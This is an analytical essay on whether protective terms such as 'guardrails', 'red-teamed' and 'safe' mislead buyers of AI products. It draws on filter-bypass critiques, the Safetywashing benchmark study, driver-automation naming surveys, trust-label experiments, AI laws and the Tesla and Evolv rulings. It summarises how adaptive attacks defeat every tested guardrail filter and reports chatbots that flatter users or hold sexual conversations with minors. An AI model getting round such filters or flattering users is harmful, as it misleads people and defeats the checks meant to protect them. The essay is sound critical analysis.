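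A dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026 was about how people access a model. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products to questions about 63 closely fought races, which Gardner (2026) announced in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October's data, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

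McQue (2026) reported Anthropic's reply in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, an article for the broadcaster NPR. The company said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the part of the test that used its interface for software developers. The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on the ordinary web interface.

If the nonprofit is right, the missing safeguards do not explain the errors and make little difference to answers to questions of this kind. If Anthropic is right, its reply should worry people who use other companies' products built on Claude. Those companies generally use the developer interface, and their customers may have heard that Claude has safeguards without knowing that some of them belong to Anthropic's own website or app. Either way, "Claude has election safeguards" would be true but would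 not tell users whether the safeguards apply to the product they use or make much difference to the answers they get.

### Critics who also have something to sell

Schulhoff makes the harshest criticism of these products in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*: "Guardrails don't work." He ran HackAPrompt, a large public contest in attacking language models, and has worked with researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He also sells courses, a certificate and private testing in AI red-teaming.

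His best argument is that sellers test their filters with prompts people wrote to attack other models. They usually run a fixed list of these prompts through the filter and count how many get past. Schulhoff and his colleagues instead used attacks that changed in response to the defence, and he reports that every defence they tried broke easily. This fits Young's results for the filters that scored best on public prompts.

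Schulhoff also argues that nobody could verify a claim of 99% by testing every possible prompt, because there are far more of them than atoms in the universe. This argument is weaker, because a random sample of a few thousand real messages would give a good estimate of how a filter handles ordinary traffic, though not determined attackers.

A filter that an expert can defeat in an hour may still be useful, because it may stop most of what curious pupils type. Schulhoff replies that filters did not deter people in live challenges, but those people had come to break the filters, which most pupils aren't trying to do. He also argues that a chatbot without access to data or tools hardly needs protection, since users could get the same harmful text elsewhere. That may be true for someone looking for dangerous instructions, but not for a pupil who asks for help with an essay and receives harmful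 dieting advice.

Schulhoff describes a typical sale in an account he calls "somewhat speculative". A security company runs an automated attack tool on a customer's chatbot and finds alarming failures, as such tools always do. The company then offers a filter that it says will catch almost all of them, and the worried customer buys it. He concludes that filters probably make their buyers overconfident.

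Mindgard gives a less sweeping account of how that could happen. It says buyers who want to try a filter often lack the skill to write realistic attacks, so they ask the seller how to test it. The trial looks like the buyer's own, but the seller's idea of a good test determines the result. Mindgard says several customers came to it after finding a large gap between claimed and real detection rates.

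This is the mechanism that critics of loose wording have in mind, and in this case the misleading claim is a number. But Mindgard doesn't say how many customers there were or how large the gap was, and satisfied buyers have less reason to call a testing company. Mindgard also says it has yet to see a filter that cannot be bypassed, but a filter fails that test if a single attempt gets through. Neither Mindgard nor Schulhoff measured what buyers believed before and after a purchase.

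### When a safety score measures general ability

A developer can also advertise a better score on a test that has "safety" in its description. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such tests measure anything other than a model's general capability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. For each safety test, they then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that test matched their ranking by capabilities score.

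A correlation of 100% means both rankings put the models in the same order, and a negative value means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the last two, their correlation is 90%.

| Safety test | What a good score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
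| TruthfulQA | It does not repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge that could help to make weapons | −87.5% |

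For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore behaved much like two more tests of ability. Around half of the safety tests in the study had this problem. A developer could train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise and announce a safer product, even though the new model might flatter users more and know more about biological weapons.

An improvement on a safety test can be useful even if scores on that test correlate highly with general capability. A chatbot that repeats fewer myths about medicines will probably hurt fewer people, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability can improve properties such as truthfulness, but note that it also makes misuse more dangerous, so the total risk may not fall. Their method shows whether a test can separate safety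 work from general progress, which is important to research funders. A school buying a chatbot cares more about how often it gives pupils harmful answers.

The exact correlations come from a set of 2024 models that ranged from very small ones to some of the largest then available for download. A group of more similar models might produce different correlations, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change.

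Later results partly support the idea that larger models are not automatically safer. Young found that the smaller version did better than the larger one in two families of filters, and Kang and colleagues also found that larger filters were not always better. This support is only indirect, because filters are not chat models. GPT-6.1 Astra is a more direct example. According to Gangwar, it was expected to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially in working without human help, but OpenAI judged it not safe enough to release.

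The meaning of "safetywashing" has started to widen. Staufer and colleagues apply "a weaker form" of the term to developers who publish general safety principles but disclose the evidence selectively. That complaint is fair, but it is unrelated to whether a test measures capability. A reader who knows the term from Ren and colleagues could wrongly assume that Staufer and colleagues are criticizing the developers' tests.

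## Experiments and surveys on how people read protective names

No computer-science preprint appears to report a controlled experiment on how much protection readers expect from an AI product labelled "guardrails", "safe" or "red-teamed". Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, for example in marketing research. The available evidence about what readers believe is indirect, because it concerns other words and mostly other products.

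In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people perceive guardrails by varying how a chatbot refuses a request. Their 480 participants reacted far less negatively to a vague, general answer than to a flat refusal. The researchers did not vary what the chatbot's maker calls the protection, or ask participants to guess what a product with "guardrails" would stop.

The closest match is an experiment on AI in cars, reported in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024). 478 people read a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", attributed to experts, and then three stories about AI that helps a driver plan, park or steer. The stories were the same for both groups except for the label. Both groups held the AI about equally responsible and felt about equally confident driving with it (3.42 out of 5 for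 "trustworthy" and 3.50 for "reliable"). The "trustworthy" group expected the technology to be easier to use and thought it more benevolent. But these were the only differences in 13 comparisons, and Dorsch and Deroy had predicted the opposite for benevolence, so they may be due to chance.

This result counts against the idea that one word can transform trust, but the test was weak. Both words are flattering, and no group read about the same AI without either of them, so both could have raised trust equally. Participants also started with a definition, which few product pages offer, and term drift misleads people when they have to supply the meaning themselves.

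### Five names for driver assistance

Stronger evidence about names comes from a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit. IIHS interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone in 2018 (Teoh, *What's in a name?*, 2020). It announced the results in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

The survey covered five systems then on sale: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name that Audi and Acura both used. All five could steer and control speed at the same time but required the driver to stay attentive. Each participant heard two randomly chosen names, without the brand or any description, and said whether various activities would be safe with the system on. About 800 people therefore judged each name.

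Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for every other name. Respondents were also most likely to think it safe to look at scenery, read a book, text or talk on a phone when asked about Autopilot. Six percent thought a nap would be fine, compared with 3% for the other systems. With 800 answers per name, the margin of error on the 15-point gap in the hands-off question is about five points, so chance does not explain that gap.

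Prior knowledge might help explain the 48% for Autopilot. The interviewers did not mention Tesla, but Autopilot was already famous, and some participants had probably heard stories about Teslas that drive themselves. The figure could reflect the word, Tesla's reputation or both. Few participants had driven a car with such a system, so personal experience is an unlikely cause, but hearsay remains possible. Responses to the other four names also differed much less from each other, although "Super" seems to promise more than "Assist". If wording alone had a very strong effect, Super Cruise might have stood out too.

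People may have expected too little of Super Cruise. Cadillac designed it to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods while a camera checks that they are watching the road. Yet at most a third of participants thought hands-off driving would be safe with the system.

The survey recorded opinions about imaginary drives, not behaviour. IIHS pointed to fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but nobody knows what those drivers thought the name meant. Teoh (2019) told a working group in Maryland that car insurers pay for all of IIHS's work (*Driving Automation Research Program*). Insurers gain from fewer crashes, so they have some reason to prefer cautious names, but no obvious reason to single out one manufacturer.

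*Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation* examined terms instead of particular products. An online sample of drivers rated 13 common terms from 1 (the human driver is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible), with separate ratings for steering, speed and monitoring. In several cases the ratings did not match the technical definitions. The same method would work for "guardrail", with a scale from "asks the model to behave" to "makes the harmful output impossible".

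AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* reports that 40% of 1,003 American drivers surveyed by AAA, a motoring organisation, expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. The survey found a real misunderstanding, but the 40% does not show that the names caused it, because there is no figure for a plainer name to compare it with.

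A second IIHS study found confusion that had little to do with names. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes and interpreted the icons on its dashboard. Most of those without training struggled to tell when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane. A short briefing helped many notice, but they often still could not explain why it had happened.

IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three partially automated driving systems, roughly 200 for each. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

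If the name were the main influence, Autopilot should have come first in the 2022 survey, as it did in the telephone survey. But owners know more about a system than its name. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The groups also differed in age and sex, and some people may have chosen a car because they wanted it to do the driving. The survey cannot separate the name's effect from these other influences, but it does show that regular use does not always correct a mistaken belief.

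### One car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, avoided the problem of Tesla's fame by using two invented names. Researchers trained 90 drivers who had never used a partially automated driving system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that stressed its capabilities and convenience, and the other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to Cadillac's Super Cruise. Neither set of material contained false information or left out anything important for safety.

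The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car could detect hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road, although all the training material explicitly said that it could not. It was also more willing to do distracting things, such as talk on a phone.

Participants then drove about 31 miles (50 km) on a highway while cameras and sensors recorded what they did. The AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. They were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off. At the 60 mph speed limit, a car travels 440 feet (134 metres) in five seconds.

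This study is the best evidence here that a favourable description can change both belief and action. The slow responses matter more than the hands-off driving, which Super Cruise allows. A researcher sat in the passenger seat throughout, so participants may have been more careful than they would have been alone.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the name, because the training text changed with it. "AutonoDrive" with a cautious brochure might not have made people overconfident. But changing both together may be the more realistic test for buyers of AI products, since a company that advertises "built-in guardrails" is unlikely to go on to explain what they miss. The result also shows that people can be overconfident even when everything they have read is true.

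The mistaken expectations lasted. In the journal version of the study, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024) report that most of the differences between the two groups persisted after the drive. The AAA Foundation paid for the research.

### What "private" browsing hides

People can watch a car steer, but they seldom see the protection in privacy software or an AI filter succeed or fail, so they depend more on the words used to describe it.

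In private browsing mode, a web browser doesn't keep the history, cookies or temporary files after a session ends. It mainly protects people from others who use the same device. For *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), Yuxi Wu, Miranda Wei and colleagues showed each of 460 participants one of 13 explanations of the mode. Twelve came from the desktop and mobile versions of six popular browsers, and the other was a control. Participants then answered questions about what would happen in various browsing situations.

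Many participants overestimated the protection that private browsing mode offers, according to UChicago News. Science News' *Private web browsing doesn’t mean no one is watching* reports that about a quarter wrongly believed the mode hid their device's IP address, which websites can use to estimate a visitor's location. The researchers suggested that browser companies avoid sweeping promises such as Opera's "your secrets are safe".

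In *Private browsing*, Cranor also blames the name. She argues that "private" suggests much more protection than the mode gives, that the browsers' explanations did little to correct this, and that the myths may be hard to dispel without renaming the mode. This is plausible, but the experiment compared different explanations, not different names, so it does not show what a new name would achieve. With about 35 people per explanation, it could also miss modest differences between them.

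The finding about explanations is still a problem for sellers who use a strong word and qualify it further down the page. Khan Academy's warning about its AI tutor's errors is honest and useful, but it may not fully correct the impression readers got from "red teaming".

Differential privacy is a mathematical technique that adds random noise to data or statistics so that the results reveal very little about any one person. In *I need a better description* (2021), participants read about an organisation that wanted their information. Some then read one of six descriptions of differential privacy, while a control group read nothing about privacy protection. All of them judged whether specific statements were true, for example that a criminal or foreign government could learn their salary by hacking the organisation.

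The correct answer depends on how the organisation uses the technique. If it collects everyone's exact salary and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes, a hacker could still steal the exact figures. If each person's device adds the noise before sending anything, the organisation has no exact figures to steal. Both arrangements are differential privacy, so people cannot tell from the term alone whether their data is safe from hackers.

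Questions like these measure perceived protection better than asking how much someone trusts a product, because the answers can be right or wrong. A study of AI guardrails could ask teachers whether a filter would stop a pupil who rewords a refused question, or whether it also checks the chatbot's replies. It could then compare their answers with how the product works.

### Seals of approval

A certification label is a claim of protection made by someone other than the product's maker. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with fictional AI systems, including one that decides which job applicants get an interview. Some participants saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant. In all three, the label raised trust in the system and people's stated intention to use it.

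| Experiment | Participants | Label | Rise in intention to use, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 people reached through social media and direct messages | Simple | 1.10 |
| Second | 232 people reached in the same way | Simple | 2.21 |
| Second | The same group | With seven principles listed | 2.46 |
| Third | 846 people, from a sample representative of the UK | With seven principles listed | 0.55 |

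The label with seven principles raised intention by about two and a half points among people recruited through social media, but by only about half a point in the British sample. The effect was smaller even though the third experiment told participants when a system had *not* received a label, which would be expected to increase the effect. The larger figures are therefore a poor guide to the general public.

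Participants who saw a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less, though the study measured their intentions, not actual use. If "red-teamed" works the same way, a seller who uses the term loosely could make a more careful competitor who doesn't use it look worse.

None of this shows that labels mislead people. In the third experiment, participants read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. This was true in the fictional scenario, so participants had good reason to trust the system more. To test whether a label misleads people, researchers would need to attach it to products with different levels of demonstrated protection and see whether people could tell the products apart.

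In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This could partly explain the larger effect that de Almeida and colleagues found, since they described an impressive issuer. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) attributes another explanation to Wischnewski and colleagues, which is that labels may work best on systems that people find moderately trustworthy and do little for systems they already strongly trust or distrust.

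The participants in that study also wanted verification more than anything else a seal could offer, but they understood verification seals least. A school that wants a tested chatbot could have a similar problem with the label "red-teamed" if it doesn't know what testing the term covers.

*Why So Skeptical?* reports an experiment with 757 participants in which scepticism towards security and privacy seals on websites made consumers mistrust the provider and feel less protected. A protective word could likewise make readers who suspect a sales trick feel less protected, and an average over all readers would hide this.

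OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Certification at first raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but these effects faded once they had used the system. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, however, most of the false expectations remained after the drive, possibly because 31 miles of highway gave drivers few chances to see the system miss a hazard. A school similarly has little chance to notice its filter's failures if the filter leaves no record of what it misses.

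### When trust falls and behaviour stays the same

The critics' claim holds only if people act on what they believe. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested this in a preregistered experiment on 2,610 people. The flattering chatbot was instructed to treat participants' behaviour in a personal conflict as justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a label saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read the same warning plus a statement that this can harm relationships.

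Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust only slightly. The largest drop was 0.18 standard deviations. With a drop of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

The researchers measured the chatbot's influence by asking participants whether they had been in the right and whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the situation. Neither answer changed reliably. For the explicit warnings, the best estimates were a fall of 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations in participants' belief that they had been right, and almost no change in their intention to make amends.

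The title slightly overstates these results. The researchers decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible only if the data ruled out anything as large as 0.15. Only one of the four comparisons between an explicit warning and no label met this rule. The study was too small to rule out that the warnings reduced the chatbot's influence by about as much as they reduced trust. Participants also said they were less likely to use the chatbot again, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. That intention matters more to a company that sells subscriptions than the chatbot's influence on whether a customer apologises to a friend.

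The researchers suggest three reasons why influence might not change along with trust. A warning addresses people's considered judgement, while flattery may work by making them feel understood, and that feeling did not change. People may accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it flatters them. A warning may also make people think they understand the system, which can encourage them to rely on it. The UK AI Security Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence helped fund the work. Two of the researchers work at Microsoft and one at Google DeepMind.

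*Safety Nudges* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Nearly all of its 45 participants reported greater awareness of the risks after two weeks of on-screen reminders, but they showed no clear change in how they used chatbots. In a sample this small, only a large change would have been easy to detect.

An average shift in trust does not show how many purchases a misleading word changes, because a purchase is usually a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a school will buy a chatbot if it believes the filter stops at least 80% of harmful requests. If the word "guardrails" raises its estimate from 85% to 95%, the school buys the product either way. If the word raises the estimate from 75% to 85%, the school buys a product it would otherwise have rejected. The number of changed decisions therefore depends on how many buyers are close to their threshold. Even when the word does not change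 the purchase, it may cause problems later if the school checks the chatbot's conversations less often because it expects fewer failures.

Some buyers may stay with a company even after learning that it made a false claim. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine a health insurer. Participants who learned that the insurer had falsely claimed to use AI judged it no more harshly, and were no less willing to renew, than those whose insurer had truthfully claimed to use it. Falsely denying the use of AI did hurt the insurer. But claiming to use AI doesn't promise protection, and people might well be angrier to learn that nobody had tested a "red-teamed" product.

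### From consumers to professional buyers

Nearly all of these participants were drivers, internet users or people recruited online. Many AI products have professional buyers, who can ask for test reports, run a trial or write a requirement into the contract, and who answer to someone if the product fails. These are good reasons to expect fewer mistakes from them than from a driver who hears a name over the telephone.

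Surveys of professionals from Sophos and the Ponemon Institute suggest that few buyers fully trust their vendors, but most still use information from marketers. Neither result shows how often buyers test a claim before signing a contract, or what they think a guardrail will stop.

General familiarity with AI may not be enough to protect a buyer. In the three experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, people who rated their own understanding of AI more highly never trusted the fictional systems significantly less, and in one experiment they trusted them slightly more. People can rate their understanding highly without knowing how to evaluate a product, so this finding is little evidence about how an experienced security team would respond. It may be more relevant to a head teacher who has to choose a chatbot without such a team.

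Expertise could make the initial misreading of "red-teamed" worse. A teacher who has never met the term may expect little from it, while a security officer who knows its cybersecurity sense may picture a staged attack. The officer is also more likely to ask for the report, and would learn from it that the testers had only typed prompts into a chat window. Researchers could compare the two effects by giving teachers and security officers the same product page, then recording what they expect the product to stop and which documents they request before buying.

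## How laws used these terms and how enforcers judged them

Governments can order a company to hand over its test results, which few buyers can do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government how the models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" and what the developers had done in response. The order used the broad definition of AI red-teaming that NIST later used in its glossary. NIST was to write guidance for the tests, and until it did, companies had to report any red-team testing they had conducted on certain dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves.

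A developer that had spent six months testing for biological weapons risks and one that had spent an afternoon could both comply with the Order by reporting what they found. A developer that hadn't tested for those risks had nothing to report. But the Order used red-teaming to inform officials, who could judge how thorough each test was, and didn't treat it as proof of safety. A company could release its model even if the results were bad. President Trump revoked the Order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have required regular reports.

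### A named activity, a result or a document

The European Union's AI Act sets a higher standard. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". An annex gives red teaming as an example of such testing. The half-hour exercise behind the hypothetical Chatbot A would probably fall short because it isn't state of the art, though the Act itself doesn't specify what testing would be enough.

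A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills some of that gap. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code lists red-teaming as one of several evaluation methods. Under the code, evaluations should be scientifically rigorous and, with some exceptions, involve independent outside evaluators. A company could therefore satisfy the code without doing anything called red-teaming, if its other tests were good enough.

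California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions neither red teaming nor guardrails in its rules on testing and disclosure. It requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders were involved, which can be zero. Developers write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little can comply easily. They may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years.

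New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Weak tests would still have been legal, but anyone with access to the records could have seen their flaws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

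| Law | What it requires | Would a weak exercise satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | A result, reported to the government | Yes, if the company reported it |
| EU AI Act | A named activity, with documentation | Probably not, but the Act sets no minimum |
| EU code of practice | Rigorous evaluation, by a choice of methods | No, if regulators enforce the wording |
| California's SB 53 | Published documents, including summaries of results | Yes, if the framework promises no more and the summary is honest |
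| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Chiefly published documents, as in California | Largely as in California |

None of these laws would help a school choose a homework chatbot. They apply to developers of very large models, and SB 53 concerns only catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The harm from a chatbot giving one pupil dangerous dieting advice is far below that threshold.

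SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. If a developer said it had red-teamed a model against biological weapons when two employees had spent an afternoon typing questions, a prosecutor could call the claim misleading. But the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and the developer could point out that its exercise fits the definition in the US government's glossary. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added this exemption while revising the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The rules for large developers start at $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum fine would be at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

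### Signs that officials want more than the word

Some public documents suggest that regulators do not take protective words at face value, despite critics' fears. In SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Legislators would have had little reason to pass the law if they had accepted those frameworks as assurance.

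In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test, monitor and restrict chatbots that act as companions. *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids’ AI Chatbot Exposure* (Ticong, 2025) lists the subjects of the orders, which include what the companies tell parents in advertising and disclosures. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The orders show that the agency wanted details of the testing, but not that it disbelieved the companies.

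Ticong also describes an open letter in which 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would use all their powers against firms that put children at risk. The letter referred to reports that chatbots had held sexual conversations with minors or pretended to be therapists. The attorneys general objected mainly to this behavior, which a state could act on even if the companies had never advertised any safeguards. Such enforcement would therefore reveal little about what parents thought "safe" meant.

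In March 2026 Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the FTC to object to the advertising of toys with built-in chatbots, some of which sellers describe as "a safe, gentle friend". They contrasted such claims with product tests in which some plush toys told users where to find knives at home or how to light a match, and a plush bunny had sexually explicit conversations (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The maker of a plush bear suspended sales of all its AI toys and took steps to fix the problems. The senators asked the FTC to investigate and, where needed, to seek court orders against deceptive marketing. They argued that the sellers' claims are largely unsubstantiated and "could therefore be deemed unfair and deceptive", which is their opinion about the law, not a finding.

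These examples come from officials who chose to speak up. Officials reassured by the term "red-teamed" would have had no reason to write a letter, so the examples probably make regulators look more sceptical than they are on average.

### Tesla and the word "Autopilot"

The most developed ruling on a name that suggests protection concerns Tesla's cars. From May 2021, Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website for features that help a driver steer and control speed. It also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations against both of Tesla's licences, alleging that the advertising presented the cars as practically autonomous. The DMV wrote in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California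 State Law* (2025) that cars with those features could not drive themselves when the advertisements ran and "cannot now".

Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that, at a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers said that numerous disclosures told drivers to supervise the car, and that "capability" referred to the future, when software updates would let the cars drive themselves. Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox declined to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence. Tesla later argued that "no reasonable person" would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. This fits poorly with the argument about the future, in which Tesla assumed that buyers did take the name literally and only had to wait.

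After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla, and the DMV adopted the findings on 16 December. Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla's marketing, quotes the decision at length. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla said its claim about trips with no action from the driver described a plan, but the judge rejected this explanation because the claim was in the present tense.

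"Autopilot" was harder to judge, because Tesla had long compared its system with aircraft autopilots, which still need a pilot. The judge accepted that the word was not unambiguously false. But a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant attention. The judge said the name belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead buyers while keeping some deniability.

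In this case, an innocent reading of the claim did not protect the seller. This finding matters for words such as "guardrail", which sellers can also defend by pointing to a weaker meaning.

The judge considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that even the poll presented by Tesla's own expert found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. A researcher would want to separate confusion caused by the name from confusion caused by Tesla's fame, a problem that also affects the IIHS survey. The judge could rule without doing so because the case was about whether the marketing was misleading.

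The judge ordered a 30-day suspension of both licences. The DMV softened this by permanently staying the suspension of the manufacturing licence and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The case ended in a change of wording to comply with an order, without a settlement. The judge had also rejected refunds for buyers because the case hadn't established any quantifiable financial harm.

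Tesla sued to overturn the finding in a complaint dated four days before the DMV's announcement. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla filed the suit in the Superior Court of California. Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were actually confused about whether they could leave the driving to the car. It also says that the agency had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. Critics of loose wording also have to answer the first argument. The second doesn't help Tesla much on what the terms mean, because an agency's silence doesn't change what buyers understand.

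The order did not change the cars. Someone who bought a Tesla in 2022 has probably seen the old name many times and may never read the new marketing. If false expectations last as long as they did in the AAA Foundation's experiment, a new name will mostly help new buyers.

Buyers who sue for themselves have a harder task than the DMV. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that on 16 October a federal appeals court stopped thousands of Californian customers from suing together, for now. The customers say Tesla falsely claimed that its cars contained all the hardware needed for full self-driving. A lower court had found it likely that class members had seen the claim on Tesla's website. The three appeals judges said the buyers could not show that every member had seen it, and that the question of what each person saw before buying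 raised too many individual issues. The judges didn't decide whether the claim was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to clarify the standard.

AI products would raise the same difficulty. One school might read "built-in guardrails" on a website, another might hear it from a salesperson, and a third might buy on a colleague's recommendation without having seen the phrase. A regulator can ask whether the advertisement was misleading, but a school that sued would have to show that it had seen the advertisement, and its losses may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

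### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv marketed its Express walk-through scanner as an AI-powered alternative to the metal detector, and more than 800 American schools installed it. In November 2024 the FTC accused the company of falsely claiming that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

The FTC alleged that Evolv's Express scanner had missed weapons in several schools while stopping pupils for laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. Officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of all harmless visitors, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 of them every morning. Evolv's customers faced the same trade-off as a company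 setting a text filter's threshold. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* reports that in a 2021 test at an Ohio football stadium, the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time.

The FTC also objected to Evolv's insistence that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a metal detector. In a passage of the complaint quoted by EFF, a digital-rights group, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal.

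Of the accusations in these cases, a second one most closely resembles a dispute over the term "red-teamed", because it concerns a claim about testing. Evolv had advertised a report by a "fully independent third party" that had stress-tested the scanner in real conditions. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at their conferences. Working with a product's maker is common in AI red-teaming, and NIST includes it in its definition. The alleged deception was calling such work fully independent.

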